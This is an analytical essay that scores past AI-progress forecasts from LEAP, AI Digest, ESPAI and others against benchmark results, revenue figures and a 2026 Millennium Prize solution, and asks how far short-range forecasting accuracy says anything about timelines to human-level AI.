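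Epoch AI also says the forecasters underestimated chemical and biological risks, because they gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating in that area from medium to high, and it did. The forecast may have been too low, but this outcome alone doesn't show that, since events with a 30% chance happen nearly a third of the time.

Forecasters who expected HLMI by 2030 tended to predict higher benchmark scores than those who expected it later, but they weren't more accurate. Their mean accuracy score on the five benchmarks was −0.014, compared with +0.059 for the later group, where higher is better. That gap is tiny given that individual scores ran from about −6 to 2, and chance alone would produce one at least that large 39% of the time.

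### LEAP forecasts that events overtook

LEAP's panel is more carefully chosen than AI Digest's volunteers, and its experts predicted slower progress. In the survey wave that closed on December 20, 2025, the median expert expected the best AI to score 14% in 2026 on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, before the institute had published the forecasts.

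The jump was smaller than it sounds, since the test had only 15 problems. As one reader pointed out under the institute's post, the four leading models had each solved one problem when the panel answered, and three between them. GPT-5.2 solved five. The median forecast of 14% amounts to about two. That is still a clear underestimate, but one or two problems either way would change the percentage a lot. (Todd gives 53% for the end of 2025, perhaps from a different set of problems.)

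METR's time horizon is the length of the longest software tasks that a model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long they take a human expert. When the survey's eighth wave opened on April 20, 2026, the record was 1.5 hours. The median forecasts for the end of the year were 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that on May 8, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That exceeded the public's median forecast and was close to the other two, with more than seven months of the year left.

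The panel's median dates for a horizon of eight hours were 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2037 among the public. Eight hours is less than one and a half doublings above the Mythos result, and the record doubled during the three weeks of the survey. One jump isn't enough to establish a trend, but the experts' date now requires progress to slow sharply.

### The Millennium Prize question

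Respondents in LEAP's second wave estimated the probability that AI will "solve or substantially assist in solving" a Millennium Prize Problem by 2027, 2030 and 2040. For 2030, the median was 20.4% among experts and 20.5% among superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. For 2040, Murphy and colleagues report a median of 60% among experts.

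In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the seven Millennium Problems, the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow. Other forecasts had put such a result much later. The median answer in the December 2024 ESPAI was about 2054, as Todd notes. That was 28 years too late, even though the survey took place only 21 months before the solution was published. In June 2026 the median forecast for Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) was December 2035, but only 17 people had answered, and the question also requires publication in a peer-reviewed journal.

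The LEAP panelists may have been less wrong than they look, because they had to forecast when a solution would be officially accepted as well as when it would be found. The question counts a problem as solved only when the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prizes, accepts the solution. The institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2018) lets nobody else make an award. It also requires the solution to appear in a qualifying outlet, at least two years to pass, and mathematicians to generally accept the solution. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also helps to run LEAP, put the chance for 2027 at 2% because of the two-year rule, and gave 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040.

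The answer for 2027 will almost certainly be "no", although AI solved the problem in 2026. The answer for 2030 can be "yes" only if a qualifying outlet publishes the solution by the end of 2028 and the institute acts quickly. In the one earlier case, the Poincaré conjecture, the institute made its announcement seven years after publication. A similar delay this time would mean an announcement in 2033 or later, and the panelists who said 20% for 2030 would score better than Mayland. Their better score would come from knowing about committees or from luck, not from foreseeing what AI could do in mathematics.

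### Todd's scoring by group

In October 2026 Todd, who is on the LEAP panel, compared 18 months of forecasts with events and ranked the forecasters by group. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were the only group that had mostly been too optimistic, though only slightly. Todd's rule of thumb is that what they said would happen in six months took six to 18 months.

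Todd's forecasts also mostly underestimated the pace of progress. In August 2025, Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. It scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026, nearly reaching the 2030 figure more than three years early. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies reached $100 billion by July.

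An older and larger test gives some support for ranking experts above superforecasters. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 169 experts and superforecasters, and by 2025 it could score 38 of the 172 questions. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probabilities they had given to the actual results on three AI benchmarks and to AI reaching gold-medal standard at the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad. Experts had given these outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, and superforecasters 9.7%. For the Olympiad result alone, the figures were 8.6% and 2.3%.

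But the gap between superforecasters and experts may be closing. The two groups gave nearly the same answer on the Millennium Prize question, and superforecasters expected slightly faster progress on METR's time horizon than experts did. Todd's ranking fairly describes forecasts from 2022 to 2025, but it is a poor reason to discount superforecasters' current forecasts.

Todd's choice of questions probably exaggerates how much forecasters underestimated AI progress. Todd scores forecasts on FrontierMath, LiveCodeBench Pro, METR's time horizon, company revenue and the share of work done with AI's help. The first three test mathematics and software, where AI has advanced fastest and a machine can check the answers. None of the five involves a robot, and the robot milestones in the 2016 ESPAI were the ones researchers expected too early. Todd does mention that most forecasters correctly expected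 no large effect on GDP or employment by now. More questions of that kind would have made forecasters look more accurate.

The five questions also depended largely on whether a recent speed-up in AI progress would last. Todd explains that this was unclear in early 2025, and that many of Todd's own forecasts fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. The speed-up did last, so anyone who had expected it to end forecast too low on mathematics, coding and revenue. The five misses are therefore evidence of little more than one mistake.

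AI Digest's volunteers are also an exception to "almost everyone". Early in 2025, they correctly predicted that AI would score 40% on FrontierMath by the end of the year. Todd's figure of 32% for the end of 2026 was higher than most of the LEAP panel's forecasts.

Company leaders are the hardest group to compare, because Todd judges them on their public statements instead of the questions that the panel answered. The AI Forecast Ledger lists predictions for 2025 by Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk as misses. This doesn't necessarily contradict Todd, because something that happens six months after its deadline is a miss when forecasts are scored pass or fail, but only a small error when they are scored by how many months off they were.

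We can't tell from predictions about the next six months whether such delays are fixed or proportional to the time predicted, and the difference matters a great deal. In October 2026 Demis Hassabis predicted AGI in two to three years. If leaders are late by up to a year whatever they predict, AGI would arrive between late 2028 and late 2030. If things take up to three times as long as leaders say, it would arrive between late 2028 and late 2035.

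### From benchmark scores to dates for human-level AI

The case for moving long-range dates earlier is strongest where the same people forecast both particular abilities and human-level AI. In 2016, ESPAI respondents expected AI to take about 43 years to do mathematical research and 45 to do everything, which put mathematical research among the last human abilities they thought machines would match. If AI can do it within ten years of the survey, it is reasonable to suspect that other abilities will also come earlier than respondents expected.

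People's long-range dates also depend on how fast they think AI is improving. Someone who assumes half the true speed will slightly underestimate next year's scores, but will predict that an event 10 years away is 20 years away. So if people repeatedly underestimate short-term progress, that is a reason to move their long-range dates earlier, unless they expect progress to slow down.

However, the 2016 respondents were too optimistic about robots, and for a definition of HLMI that includes physical work, that error may matter more than their pessimism about mathematics. Solving Navier–Stokes decades earlier than forecast doesn't bring HLMI any closer if the last obstacle is a robot that can fold shirts or wire a house.

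Benchmarks also leave out much of what people do at work. Epoch AI notes that RE-Bench's tasks are tidy and give quick feedback, unlike research on a real system with millions of lines of code. Hanania, in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, accepts that people who predicted rapid improvement in AI were right, but asks where the promised growth and job losses are. This is a good objection to forecasts of economic transformation, but a weaker one to HLMI dates, which don't depend on adoption. AI revenue has also grown much faster than even AI Digest's enthusiasts expected, which partly answers Hanania.

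A forecaster can also be right about the trends but wrong about the date. In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computing power human-level AI would need, using comparisons such as the human brain, and how quickly developers would get it. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* credits Cotra with foreseeing the AI boom and the role of computing power in it, but calls the resulting date, in the 2050s, about twenty years too late. That verdict compares Cotra's date with what people expect now, since human-level AI hasn't arrived yet.

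There is little good evidence that accurate short-range forecasters have better long-range views. In the 2022 tournament, participants' accuracy on the questions that had come due was almost uncorrelated with their estimates of long-term risks, including those from AI. These estimates concerned catastrophe rather than dates, so the result bears on timelines only indirectly. The typical participant also did no better than a formula that extends the current trend, which makes it hard to learn much from individual accuracy.

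In the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, Eli Lifland observes that the forecasters in AI Digest's survey were about right on benchmarks and had a median HLMI date of 2030, which would "naively" suggest that HLMI is on track for 2030. The caution is justified because forecasters with later dates predicted the benchmarks equally well, so the same reasoning would show that HLMI is on track for their dates too. People who expect the same scores next year can still disagree about how high a score would mean human-level AI, and so differ by decades on when it will arrive.

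Success on short-range questions should count for more when the rival views implied different results. For example, if AGI by 2035 has a 70% chance on one view and a 20% chance on another, a reader who thinks the two views are equally likely to be right should have an overall probability of 45%. If the past year's benchmark results were twice as likely on the first view as on the second, the reader should give the first view two-thirds of the weight, which raises the overall probability to 53%. If the results were equally likely on both views, it stays at 45%. LEAP's misses are more like the first case, and AI Digest's results are like the second.

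Choosing questions for this purpose before the answers are known would help. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause a catastrophe by 2100 looked for questions with answers due by 2030 that would change their minds the most. Nobody seems to have done the same for timelines, where the obvious candidates are questions about jobs and physical tasks instead of another mathematics test.

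The 2022 tournament includes one question that comes close, on whether Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. The result will favor the experts by nine to one if he does, but if he doesn't, it will favor the superforecasters by only 99 to 91, which is hardly any evidence.
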